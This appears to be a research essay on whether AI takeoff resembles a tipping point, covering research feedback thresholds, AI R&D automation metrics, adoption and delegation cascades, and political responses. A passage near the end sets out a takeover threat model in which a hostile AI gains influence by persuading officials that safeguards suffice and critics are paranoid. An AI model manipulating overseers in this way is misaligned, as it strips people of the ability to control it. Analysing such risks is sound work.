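Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion with the recursive reproduction number, R. Suppose growing difficulty alone would reduce the effect of an improvement at a rate of 50 per cent a year, and a development cycle takes six months. The effect then shrinks by about 4 per cent a year if R is 0.9 and grows by about 4 per cent a year if R is 1.1, taking nearly 18 years to double. If R is 2, it doubles in about two years. A company just past the threshold would therefore have almost the same recent history as one just short of it.

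Fast progress doesn't show that R has passed 1 either, since extra chips or staff could give a company its best year ever without changing R. Critical slowing down would in principle appear here too, because the effects of each improvement take longer to fade as R approaches 1. But AI companies release only a few major models a year, which is probably too few to detect it.

### What to measure

Burtsev recommends measuring the four parts of his model directly: gain, operational closure, hardening and delay. The most useful sign would be that each increase in AI's research ability was becoming more effective at producing the next one.

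Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between inputs, and how much AI contributes to technical advances. With the first two, outsiders could calculate the return to research instead of assuming that it is 1. They would need training compute figures for recent models, and those figures have been scarce since 2024.

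The contribution of AI is the hardest to measure. The best method would be a large randomised trial in which some researchers get a newer model and the rest keep the old one. If productivity varied between researchers by about 50 per cent (one standard deviation), a company would need about 170 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent gain, and more than 1,000 in each to tell a 15 per cent gain from a 9 per cent one. Comparing models five ECI points apart would make the two easier to distinguish, because the gains would compound to about 100 per cent and 54 per cent. However, the trial would show the average effect over five points and might miss a recent rise.

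Companies could test whether compute is a bottleneck by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, and both. Suppose that doubling both would double the speed of progress. If the managers say that doubling either alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast, then staff and compute can replace each other. If they say that doubling either alone wouldn't help, each is a bottleneck for the other. Their answers would be opinions, though from people who choose between staff and compute every week.

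Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, most of which track how much work AI does or how well people can oversee it. Some would also help to locate the threshold:

| Metric | What it could show | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Whether algorithms are improving faster | More staff and chips also speed this up, and results may differ between small and large models |
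| Performance of people, AI, and both together on the same research tasks | Whether people still add something | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether checking AI's work is becoming a bottleneck | Tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| Division of compute between activities | How much goes on running AI researchers | A large share may reflect inefficient use |
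| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether AI is replacing staff | Cheaper chips can also raise the share |

A shift in spending from wages to compute may not mean that AI is doing more of the research. In Whitfill and Wu's data, spending shifted this way between 2014 and 2024, years in which they assume AI did none of the research. Chan and colleagues warn that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, and they recommend using several together. Because some of the figures are commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies could report them confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry totals. Industry-wide figures would also be useful because, in Burtsev's model, a group of laboratories can pass the threshold together while each is still below it alone.

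Anthropic and OpenAI have begun some of this reporting, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Anthropic has reported on its contributors' productivity, the role of AI in development, its ability to oversee AI agents, and the resources it uses. OpenAI's figures include the speed of experiments and how often people have to step in during tasks of different lengths. The paper does not list the growth of algorithmic efficiency among the figures from either company. Without that number, one could not calculate whether the threshold was near, even knowing exactly how much of the research Claude was leading.

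## Could adoption, the economy or politics shift suddenly while AI improves smoothly?

Even if AI research stays below its threshold and each model is only slightly better than the last, the use of AI could jump. Suppose each firm hands a job to AI once the AI's reliability passes the level it requires, and that these requirements follow a bell curve with an average of 90 per cent. The table shows what share of firms would use AI as its reliability improves from 88 to 92 per cent.

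| Reliability of AI | 88% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar requirements (standard deviation 1 point) | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| Varied requirements (standard deviation 5 points) | 34% | 42% | 50% | 58% | 66% |

In the first row, almost the whole market switches within four points of improvement. The shift is sudden, but it would be a tipping point only if each adopter made others more likely to adopt, perhaps because more trained staff and better software became available.

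Suppose that each ten-point rise in adoption lowers every firm's reliability requirement by 0.4 points. If firms have similar requirements, adoption rises slowly to about 9 per cent at a reliability of 88.3 per cent, then jumps to 99 per cent once reliability reaches 88.4 per cent. If reliability later fell back to 88 per cent, 97 per cent of firms would still use AI. They would abandon it only if reliability fell below about 87.6 per cent.

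When firms' requirements vary, the same influence between firms makes the curve steeper but creates no threshold. A threshold exists in this example only if universal adoption lowers requirements by more than about 2.5 times their standard deviation. We can't work out either the reduction or the standard deviation from the share of firms that use AI.

### Four moves between jobs

Gersbach, Komarov and von Maydell (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence as Self-Learning Capital*, modelled an economy in which a gradually growing stock of knowledge causes workers to change jobs abruptly. They call AI "self-learning capital" because it improves through use. One sector produces the goods that people consume. A few large firms develop AI, and an applied research sector designs blueprints for new products. More blueprints give AI more uses to learn from, while AI developers pass on knowledge that helps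 the researchers. Each AI firm's technology in a given period is

AI = blueprints^q × (1 + θ × AI workers)

where "blueprints" means the stock from the period before, θ (theta) is the productivity of AI workers, and q lies between 0 and 1, so that learning has diminishing returns. In the paper's numerical example q is 0.2, so twice as many blueprints make AI only about 15 per cent better.

In the example, 60 per cent of people are low-skilled and can work only in production. Another 30 per cent are high-skilled, and 10 per cent are entrepreneurs, who own the AI firms. Both of these groups can work in any sector. Everyone works where they earn the most, and each tipping point is the number of blueprints at which one group changes sector. The last column follows from the example's parameters.

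| Tipping point | Who moves | Reason | Growth in blueprints afterwards, per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Entrepreneurs, from production to AI | AI wages and extra profits together exceed a production wage | 3% |
| Second | High-skilled workers, from production to AI | AI wages alone exceed production wages | 12% |
| Third | High-skilled workers, from AI to applied research | Research wages overtake AI wages | 93% |
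| Fourth | Entrepreneurs, from AI to applied research | Research wages exceed AI wages plus the extra profits | 120% |

The first two moves come in periods 2 and 4, and the other two in periods 33 and 37. High-skilled workers leave AI because doubling the number of blueprints doubles research wages relative to production wages, but raises AI wages by only 15 per cent. After the fourth move nobody develops AI any more, but it keeps improving by about 17 per cent per period through use alone. Gersbach and colleagues admit that this stark result comes from their simplifying assumptions.

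Only the first tipping point separates two lasting outcomes. If the stock of blueprints is below a critical level, nobody moves and growth never starts, but once the stock exceeds that level, the other three moves follow on their own. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that public research could help an economy cross this threshold by making AI more useful in production. In their example, doubling that usefulness would cut the critical level to 1/32 of its original size.

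The later moves are abrupt mainly because all members of a group have the same skills and face the same choice, as if the requirements in the reliability example were all the same. Real workers differ, so they would probably move more gradually. The parameters are also illustrative, so the model shows how a smooth build-up could cause sudden shifts in employment, but not whether such shifts are likely.

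### Weak links

In this model, AI and human labour are perfect substitutes, so enough AI can make up for any shortage of workers. In the "weak links" argument, by contrast, production requires many different tasks, and those that AI can't do hold back the rest. An architect who can get drawings instantly still has to wait for planning permission and for the concrete to set. The idea resembles the economist William Baumol's 1960s work on services, whose slow productivity growth limits the growth of the whole economy.

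Weak links are a good reason to doubt that output will jump early, but less reason to doubt a late jump, because automating the last few tasks can bring the largest gains, as it can in AI research.

They could also let AI research advance faster than the economy. Cunningham and colleagues add a term to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, to account for better algorithms translating less and less into abilities of wider economic value. If the feedback in research has a strength of 1.2, above the threshold of 1, but each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency weakens that link by 0.3 per cent, the sum is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold. Algorithms then improve at a rising rate while economically useful abilities improve at a falling one.

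### What firms report

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. It then jumped to about 18 per cent, but only because the Bureau had stopped asking about AI use in "producing goods or services" and started asking about its use in any business function.

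The later figures below come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's copy of the Census series.

| Two weeks ending | 16 Nov 2025 | 22 Mar 2026 | 26 Jul 2026 | 4 Oct 2026 | 1 Nov 2026 (new wording) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US firms using AI | 17.3% | 19.1% | 21.8% | 24.6% | 25.0% |

Adoption rose by 1.8 points in the first 18 weeks, 2.7 in the next 18, and 2.8 in the ten after that. The weekly gain nearly tripled, whereas on a simple S-curve it would have grown by only about a fifth over this range. This might be the start of faster adoption, but the evidence comes from only a handful of surveys, and the share can move by more than a point between surveys.

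Another change of wording makes the autumn figures harder to interpret. An executive order of September 2026 required federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the new term appeared in the survey. The share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, although nobody has established that the wording caused the rise.

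Firms' own forecasts of AI use offer another test. In a cascade, people tend to underestimate how soon they will act, because they don't foresee how many others will act first. But in 2023 firms overestimated, expecting AI use to grow by over a quarter in six months when it grew by 14 per cent, according to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June matched this (Federal Reserve, 2026).

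Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 20 to 23 per cent of firms expected to use AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October, 24.6 per cent were using it, which is the first hint that firms may have underestimated adoption. The difference is small, and better or cheaper AI could explain it as easily as influence between firms.

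Counting firms also gives small firms the same weight as large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment. Use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to about 40 per cent in October, by Willison's averages.

Surveys of other groups give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. But nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, which is less than half a per cent a year. The Tribune's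 *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that, among small businesses that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86 per cent used AI but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

The consultancy McKinsey asks how deeply organisations use AI. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* reports that 44 per cent of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey were scaling AI across their organisation, up from 38 per cent a year earlier, while only 37 per cent saw a positive effect on operating profit. The share scaling AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent among organisations with over $1 billion in revenue but stayed at 22 per cent among smaller ones. A cascade through the whole economy should have raised the share in both groups, so the difference looks more like the result of the two groups having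 different requirements.

Spending on AI is even more uneven. Inc. Russia reports October 2026 data from Ramp, which tracks the payments of more than 85,000 American firms. The median firm spent about $16 per employee on AI that month, while the median among the top 1 per cent of spenders was $10,200 per employee. About 1 per cent of the firms supplied 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earned from the sample. AI's economic effects could therefore grow very quickly if ordinary firms started to use it as the heaviest users do, even though the share of firms using AI would hardly change.

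### When rivals delegate

Competition is one way adoption could spread from one organisation to the next. If an AI developer lets AI agents run experiments without human approval, its rivals may have to do the same or fall behind. A state could face similar pressure if another state adopts AI in its cyber defences or weapons.

Let s be the saving from delegating a task to AI, r the expected cost of accidents, and k the loss from holding back when every rival has delegated. If a share p of rivals has delegated, following them pays when

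s + kp > r, or p > (r − s) / k.

Suppose the saving is 3, the expected cost of accidents is 6, and k is 10. A company should then delegate once more than 30 per cent of its rivals have, which means two if it has four rivals. If a serious accident raises the expected cost to 9, the threshold rises to 60 per cent, and three rivals have to delegate first. But if AI becomes so reliable that the expected cost falls below 3, each company will delegate regardless of the others.

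A cascade of delegation is therefore possible only if AI is too risky for a company or government to trust when its rivals don't, but too useful to refuse once they do. Companies and governments must also know, or at least suspect, what their rivals are doing. The cascade would be hard to reverse if they had dismissed the people who used to do the work. It would stall if each new delegation made accidents more damaging for everyone, for example because they would provoke strict regulation.

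The evidence so far fits a cascade but does not establish one. In the first eight months of 2026, OpenAI greatly increased the computing power it gave to coding agents, and Anthropic let Claude lead far more of its research. The two companies may have been matching each other, or responding separately to better models. A pause by one company would be a better test, because it would change that company's behaviour without changing the technology. If its rivals then left more decisions to people, competition would be a likely reason for their earlier delegation.

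### The calls to slow down

Politics could shift suddenly without any change in AI or in what people privately think of it. Like the hidden opponents in Kuran's model, someone at an AI company who thinks development is too fast might fear losing their job or funding for saying so first.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter, appeared in July 2026, and in September the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. A joint letter is a good way to reveal hidden views. Suppose 70 of a company's 100 employees want to slow down, but each will sign only if at least 30 others do. If an organiser asks them to sign publicly one by one, nobody goes first. But if the organiser collects names in confidence and promises to publish only once there are 31, all 70 can sign. Visible support then rises from none to 70 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

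The obvious alternative explanation is that people may have changed their minds independently after reading the same news, like Max Weber's pedestrians opening their umbrellas in the rain. Security incidents involving AI agents drew wide attention over the same summer. Self-interest is another possible explanation. A company gains if its competitors slow down, and calling on everyone to slow down requires little of it until it has to do so itself. Executives may also have wanted to influence regulation that they expected anyway.

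Anonymous surveys from before and after the summer could distinguish between the first two explanations. If private support for slowing down was 60 per cent in both spring and autumn while public support rose sharply, Kuran's model would fit well. If private support rose from 20 to 60 per cent, the news probably changed people's minds. The dates alone can't show which explanation is right, because the letter, the incidents and the executives' statements came within about three months. Asking people afterwards is also unreliable, since those who change sides may prefer to say they had always held the new view.

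Public commitments are weak evidence of private views when signers give up little by making them. Technology executives signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. IBTimes UK reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a set of voluntary commitments.

The order to say "Super Intelligence" shows how hard it can be to tip a convention from above. It gave federal agencies a role somewhat like that of the confederates in the face-naming game. Two months is a short trial, but after about that long, even the president's allies mostly used the old name. Only about one in 12 posts about AI by Republican politicians used the new term. Participants in a long set of Federal Reserve panels said "AI" 141 times and the new terms 25 times.

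### Brakes that come late

Pauses, cancelled data centres and regulation can all slow AI down, but they act as damping only if they slow it more as it advances. A single pause of fixed length doesn't do this. If a company's training compute grows fourfold a year, a two-week halt leaves it about 5 per cent below where it would have been, and growth then resumes at the old rate. Pauses in response to incidents could act as damping, because more capable and more widely used AI may cause more incidents. If two-week pauses went from one a year to 13, the share of the year spent paused would rise from 4 per cent to half.

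Cancelling a data centre weakens the loop in which AI revenue pays for more chips. It has little effect on the faster software loop, at least until the company would have started using the site. Regulation can affect both research and use. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between when AI *could* replace human researchers at equal cost and when it does, because rules or slow adoption may keep people in their jobs. They also expect that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow deployment even if AI research has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

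Delay weakens all of these brakes. If the use of AI agents doubles every six months and a law takes two years to pass, use will be 16 times as high by the time the law passes. A response that would easily contain a slow change may then be too weak, or so abrupt that it causes its own shock.

Opposition can also spread through reinforcing feedback. If residents of one town stop a data centre, people elsewhere learn that it can be done, and politicians learn that opposing data centres wins votes. Resistance that had seemed marginal could then grow quickly and halt construction in many places at once.

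### Influence before output

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, has warned that slow economic growth may give false comfort. He argues that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could come before world output starts to grow noticeably faster.

Faster economic growth would require AI cheap enough for use across many industries, along with new products, factories and robots. Gaining decisive influence might require much less. A political faction might be able to afford advice from a single system that cost a million dollars a day to run, even if that system were far too expensive to transform the economy. A hostile AI might not need to take power openly if it could persuade officials that existing safeguards were sufficient and that people asking for more were paranoid.

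Kokotajlo's historical comparison is European colonial expansion. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years, much less time than any industrial revolution has taken.

Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could instead coincide with faster growth or come years after it, and he warns against relying heavily on the colonial comparison. But his argument is a strong objection to timing an AI takeoff by economic output, as Christiano's doubling test does. Weak links could hold growth near 3 per cent a year while control over important decisions passed to AI systems, or to the few people who commanded them.

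## Does a tipping-point model describe AI takeoff?

Tipping-point models describe only part of AI takeoff. AI research may well have a threshold, but otherwise it has little in common with Schelling's neighbourhoods or Granovetter's riot. Those models better fit AI adoption and the political response to AI, although nobody has measured the thresholds for either. The table compares all three processes on six features.

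| Feature | AI research | Adoption | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing feedback | Yes, of uncertain strength | Likely | Likely |
| Threshold | In theory, in a background condition | Only if firms are similar enough | Plausible |
| Abrupt change at the threshold | No | Yes, if there is a threshold | Yes, if there is a threshold |
| Two stable states | No | Possible | Possible, but so is lasting division |
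| Hysteresis | Gains last, acceleration need not | Possible | Mixed |
| People whose choices depend on one another | Not required | Yes, to an unknown degree | Yes |

### AI research

The threshold in AI research is a certain strength of feedback, not a level of AI ability. Passing it would be a contextual tip, as when an epidemic's reproduction number rises above 1. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) quotes a fitting definition from the science writer Gabrielle Walker, who describes a tipping point as the moment when internal dynamics begin to drive a change that outside forces drove before. In AI research, the outside forces are extra staff and chips.

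One objection is that the threshold comes from the mathematics and may not exist in the world. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes this point about economic models in which output depends only on accumulated capital, raised to a power α. If α is slightly below 1, growth eventually settles down, and if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity. Forecasts of explosive growth therefore depend on a "knife-edge" assumption. This is a good reason to distrust long-range predictions, but it matters less over a few years, when values just above and just below 1 give almost the same result.

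The change at the threshold isn't abrupt. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that a discontinuity would require recursive self-improvement to go suddenly from impossible to possible, but AI already helps a little with research. Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on the time window, and *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (2026) cites a warning that a tipping point may appear or disappear with that choice. For example, a thousandfold improvement over seven years would look like a vertical line on a chart of the past millennium, but researchers living through it would see a fairly steady climb.

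A tipping-point model needs two stable states, which are harder to find in AI research. A riot below its critical mass shrinks back to a few people and stays there, whereas AI research below its threshold keeps advancing without speeding itself up, so it has no stable state to leave.

*A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026), a preprint that has not been through peer review, shows what it would take to create one. It treats I. J. Good's intelligence explosion as a bifurcation, using an equation for capability X:

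rate of change of X = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX)

F is the outside push from compute and investment, and a, p and q are constants. Capability can have two stable levels if q is above zero, and can run away to infinity if q is zero. If the push stops while capability X is small, the equation makes X decline, as if engineers lost algorithms they had already developed. The lower stable state depends on this assumption. The preprint offers the equation as an analogy and does not calibrate it to AI, so it is not evidence that AI research has two stable states.

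A finite research frontier gives the feedback loop only one final state, and a tipping point in the strict sense needs two. In Burtsev's scenarios, acceleration dies out as capability approaches a limit. Capability approaches the same limit whether or not the feedback ever passes its threshold, but takes much longer to do so without any feedback. Over a few decades, this could still look very like a move between two states, with slow progress, a burst, and then slow progress at a much higher level. Someone planning for the next ten years could reasonably treat it as one.

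Whether an AI takeoff would show hysteresis depends partly on whether we measure AI's abilities or their acceleration. If the feedback weakened, the acceleration would stop but AI would keep the abilities it had gained. Past gains persist in any field of knowledge, however, including one that has never tipped. A stronger form of hysteresis could arise if laboratories had dismissed researchers or let their skills fade, because losing AI would then leave research slower than it was before AI arrived.

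The research loop also does not require a population of people making their own choices, since Burtsev's equations work even for a single laboratory whose staff all follow orders. People decide whether to hand work to AI and whether to publish their methods, and those decisions may influence rivals, but they concern adoption rather than the research loop itself.

### Adoption and politics

A model with all six features exists for adoption. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) extends Granovetter's riot example to a population in which some people always act, some never do, and the rest respond to others. Depending on the sizes of these groups, participation has either one stable level or two stable levels with an unstable one between them.

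Suppose that, of 100 firms, ten will use AI whatever the others do, 30 never will, and the other 60 will use it once 40 firms do. The number of users can then stay at either 10 or 70. If a subsidy persuades 30 of those 60 firms, the total reaches 40 and the other 30 follow. When the subsidy ends, all 70 keep using AI because the number of users is still well above 40.

If the requirements of those 60 firms are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100 users, the number of users settles at 25. It gradually returns to 25 after any subsidy ends, because the requirements are no longer bunched together.

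The entries for adoption are uncertain because nobody knows which version is closer to the truth, or how far firms influence one another instead of responding separately to better AI. If prices rose sharply and firms kept using AI at prices that would have put them off a few years earlier, that would suggest hysteresis, although the cost of switching back could have the same effect even if firms didn't influence one another.

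Political opinion has a clearer tipping mechanism, because people often hide unpopular views until enough others express them. But society could also settle into two camps. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and businesses depend on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy to it. Each camp's growth might provoke the other, and this feedback could reinforce both without tipping society as a whole to one side. The case for hysteresis is also mixed, because a new law or agency often outlasts the mood that produced it, but public support can fade within months.

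Jedlička's "social singularity" is a social discontinuity that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. Their response becomes strong enough to change how companies build AI or how governments regulate it, possibly long before the technology reaches any threshold. A prediction of takeoff could therefore turn out false because it alarmed enough people into preventing the takeoff. Jedlička also criticises accounts of AI gradually disempowering humanity for including feedback that worsens the disempowerment but none that restrains it, and cites the Luddites and the Swing Riots as evidence that people resist.

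Jedlička's work seems to be the closest anyone has come to a social threshold account of takeoff. Jedlička cites Granovetter but does not fit a threshold model, and says the mechanisms still need more explicit conditions. No published study appears to have fitted such a model to AI takeoff. The idea of a social singularity is a useful reminder that political change may come first, but it can't be used to predict how much opposition would be enough.

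### Two figures near 25 per cent

In Centola and colleagues' game, a committed minority of about 25 per cent could change the name a group used for a face. In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work. The two percentages are unrelated, so their similarity is not evidence that AI had just passed a critical mass.

The 25 per cent figure is a share of people, while the 26 per cent figure is a share of work. Committed players changed the group because the others lost money when they failed to match them. A debugging task that a person still does will not switch to AI just because AI leads other tasks. The speed of research does not jump at 25 per cent either. If the work that AI leads took no human time, raising its share from 24 to 26 per cent would make research less than 3 per cent faster.

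The share of American firms using AI, which reached 25.0 per cent in the Census survey in early November 2026, is also a weak comparison, although firms do at least make choices. Most of them are not committed to AI in the way the confederates were committed to a name, and a firm doesn't lose money every time it deals with another that has chosen differently. In the example with evenly spread requirements, adoption stopped at 25 per cent.

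### Three descriptions without a tip

In Ord's outline, human researchers first produce ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over from them, each development cycle gets shorter and the growth rate rises, making growth faster than exponential. When the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off near some limit. While the rate is rising, growth might be 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, without any critical point. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy finds a similar pattern in economic history, with the world economy doubling faster, on average, as it grew larger.

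Whether AI progress looks like a tipping point depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess program that gains 100 Elo points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 each year. Ord warns that AI progress in general has the same problem. Anyone who uses the shape of a curve to choose between descriptions should therefore choose a scale first.

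*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) divides economic history into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. In one version of the model, the economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, the economy would double every one to three weeks. In a later draft, Hanson calls this conclusion only weakly supported.

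The simplest form of the model adds together an old sector and a new one, each growing at its own constant rate. For example, the old sector might double every 15 years and the new one every year.

| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sector | 100 | 126 | 159 | 200 |
| New sector | 0.1 | 3.2 | 102 | 3,277 |
| Growth of the whole economy over the next year | 5% | 7% | 42% | 95% |

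The economy seems to take off around year 10, although neither sector's growth rate has changed. Predicting the takeoff would require finding something small that was already growing at the new rate. Hanson suggests science as a possible historical example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double.

The transition is sharper when the new mode of growth replaces the old one. In Hanson's estimates, farming took over quite suddenly because it competed with hunting for land and labour, while industry came in gradually because it complemented farming. The change could therefore be sharp if AI mainly replaces human workers, or gradual if it mainly makes them more productive. Hanson does allow that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a threshold size or level of technology.

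The historical data are not good enough to show whether growth came in distinct modes or accelerated continuously. Hanson's three-mode model fits them with an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But only 54 data points cover two million years, and nearly all of them are estimates based on population. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* accepts that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been by far the fastest, but leaves open which description explains it.

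**Bass's diffusion curve.** Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, proposed in 1969 that a product's sales depend on how many people have already bought it. *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) tested the idea on 11 consumer goods. If F is the share of eventual buyers who already own the product, the share who buy it in the next period is

(p + qF) × (1 − F)

where p is the tendency to buy independently and q is the strength of imitation. In an example by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, p is 0.1 and q is 0.41, so ownership goes from zero to 10, 23, 38, 53 and 68 per cent over five periods. There is reinforcing feedback but no critical mass, because even the first few buyers attract others.

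*Diffusion of New Products* reports that this curve has fitted many products in many countries. Lilien and his co-authors add that most of the evidence comes from products that succeeded. The basic model also assumes a fixed number of potential buyers, all of whom eventually buy. For AI that number is probably rising as models improve, so faster adoption might reflect a growing market rather than a tipping point. Bass's curve also counts only first purchases, so it cannot fall when firms try AI and then give it up.

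### If the push stopped

These descriptions can all produce a steep curve, but they predict different outcomes once a cause of growth goes away. Hanson and Bass did not write about AI compute, so their rows are inferences from their models.

| Description | If compute stopped growing | If AI stopped helping with research |
|---|---|---|
| Social tipping point | Adoption or opposition persists once past its threshold | The same |
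| Self-sustaining research loop | Acceleration continues only if better software is enough by itself | Acceleration ends, gains remain |
| Faster-than-exponential growth | The growth rate climbs only while cycles keep getting shorter | Growth returns towards its human pace |
| Growth modes | The new sector slows if it needs more chips | The old sector sets the pace again |
| Bass's curve | Adoption continues, but the market stops expanding | The same |

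In Burtsev's example of a compute limit, artificial superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and the supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. If there is twice as much compute as necessary when AI reaches human level, the weak-amplification scenario takes nearly 16 years to reach superintelligence, instead of about 12 without the limit. If the supply stopped growing then, AI would advance only about a sixth of the way from human level to superintelligence under the same formulas. The research feedback could still be above its threshold, but companies wouldn't have the hardware to run the systems it made possible.

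If AI stopped helping with research, people would also face harder problems than before. Under Burtsev's assumptions, once AI had reached human level, human researchers working without its help would make progress at a quarter of the 2026 rate.

Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes how the feedback loop between population and new ideas broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Economic growth stopped accelerating, but it didn't fall and has stayed roughly constant since. One would expect this from a self-sustaining loop that had lost its feedback but kept its other inputs. However, countries continued to train more researchers, so the case doesn't show what would happen to a laboratory that lost most of its research staff in a day.
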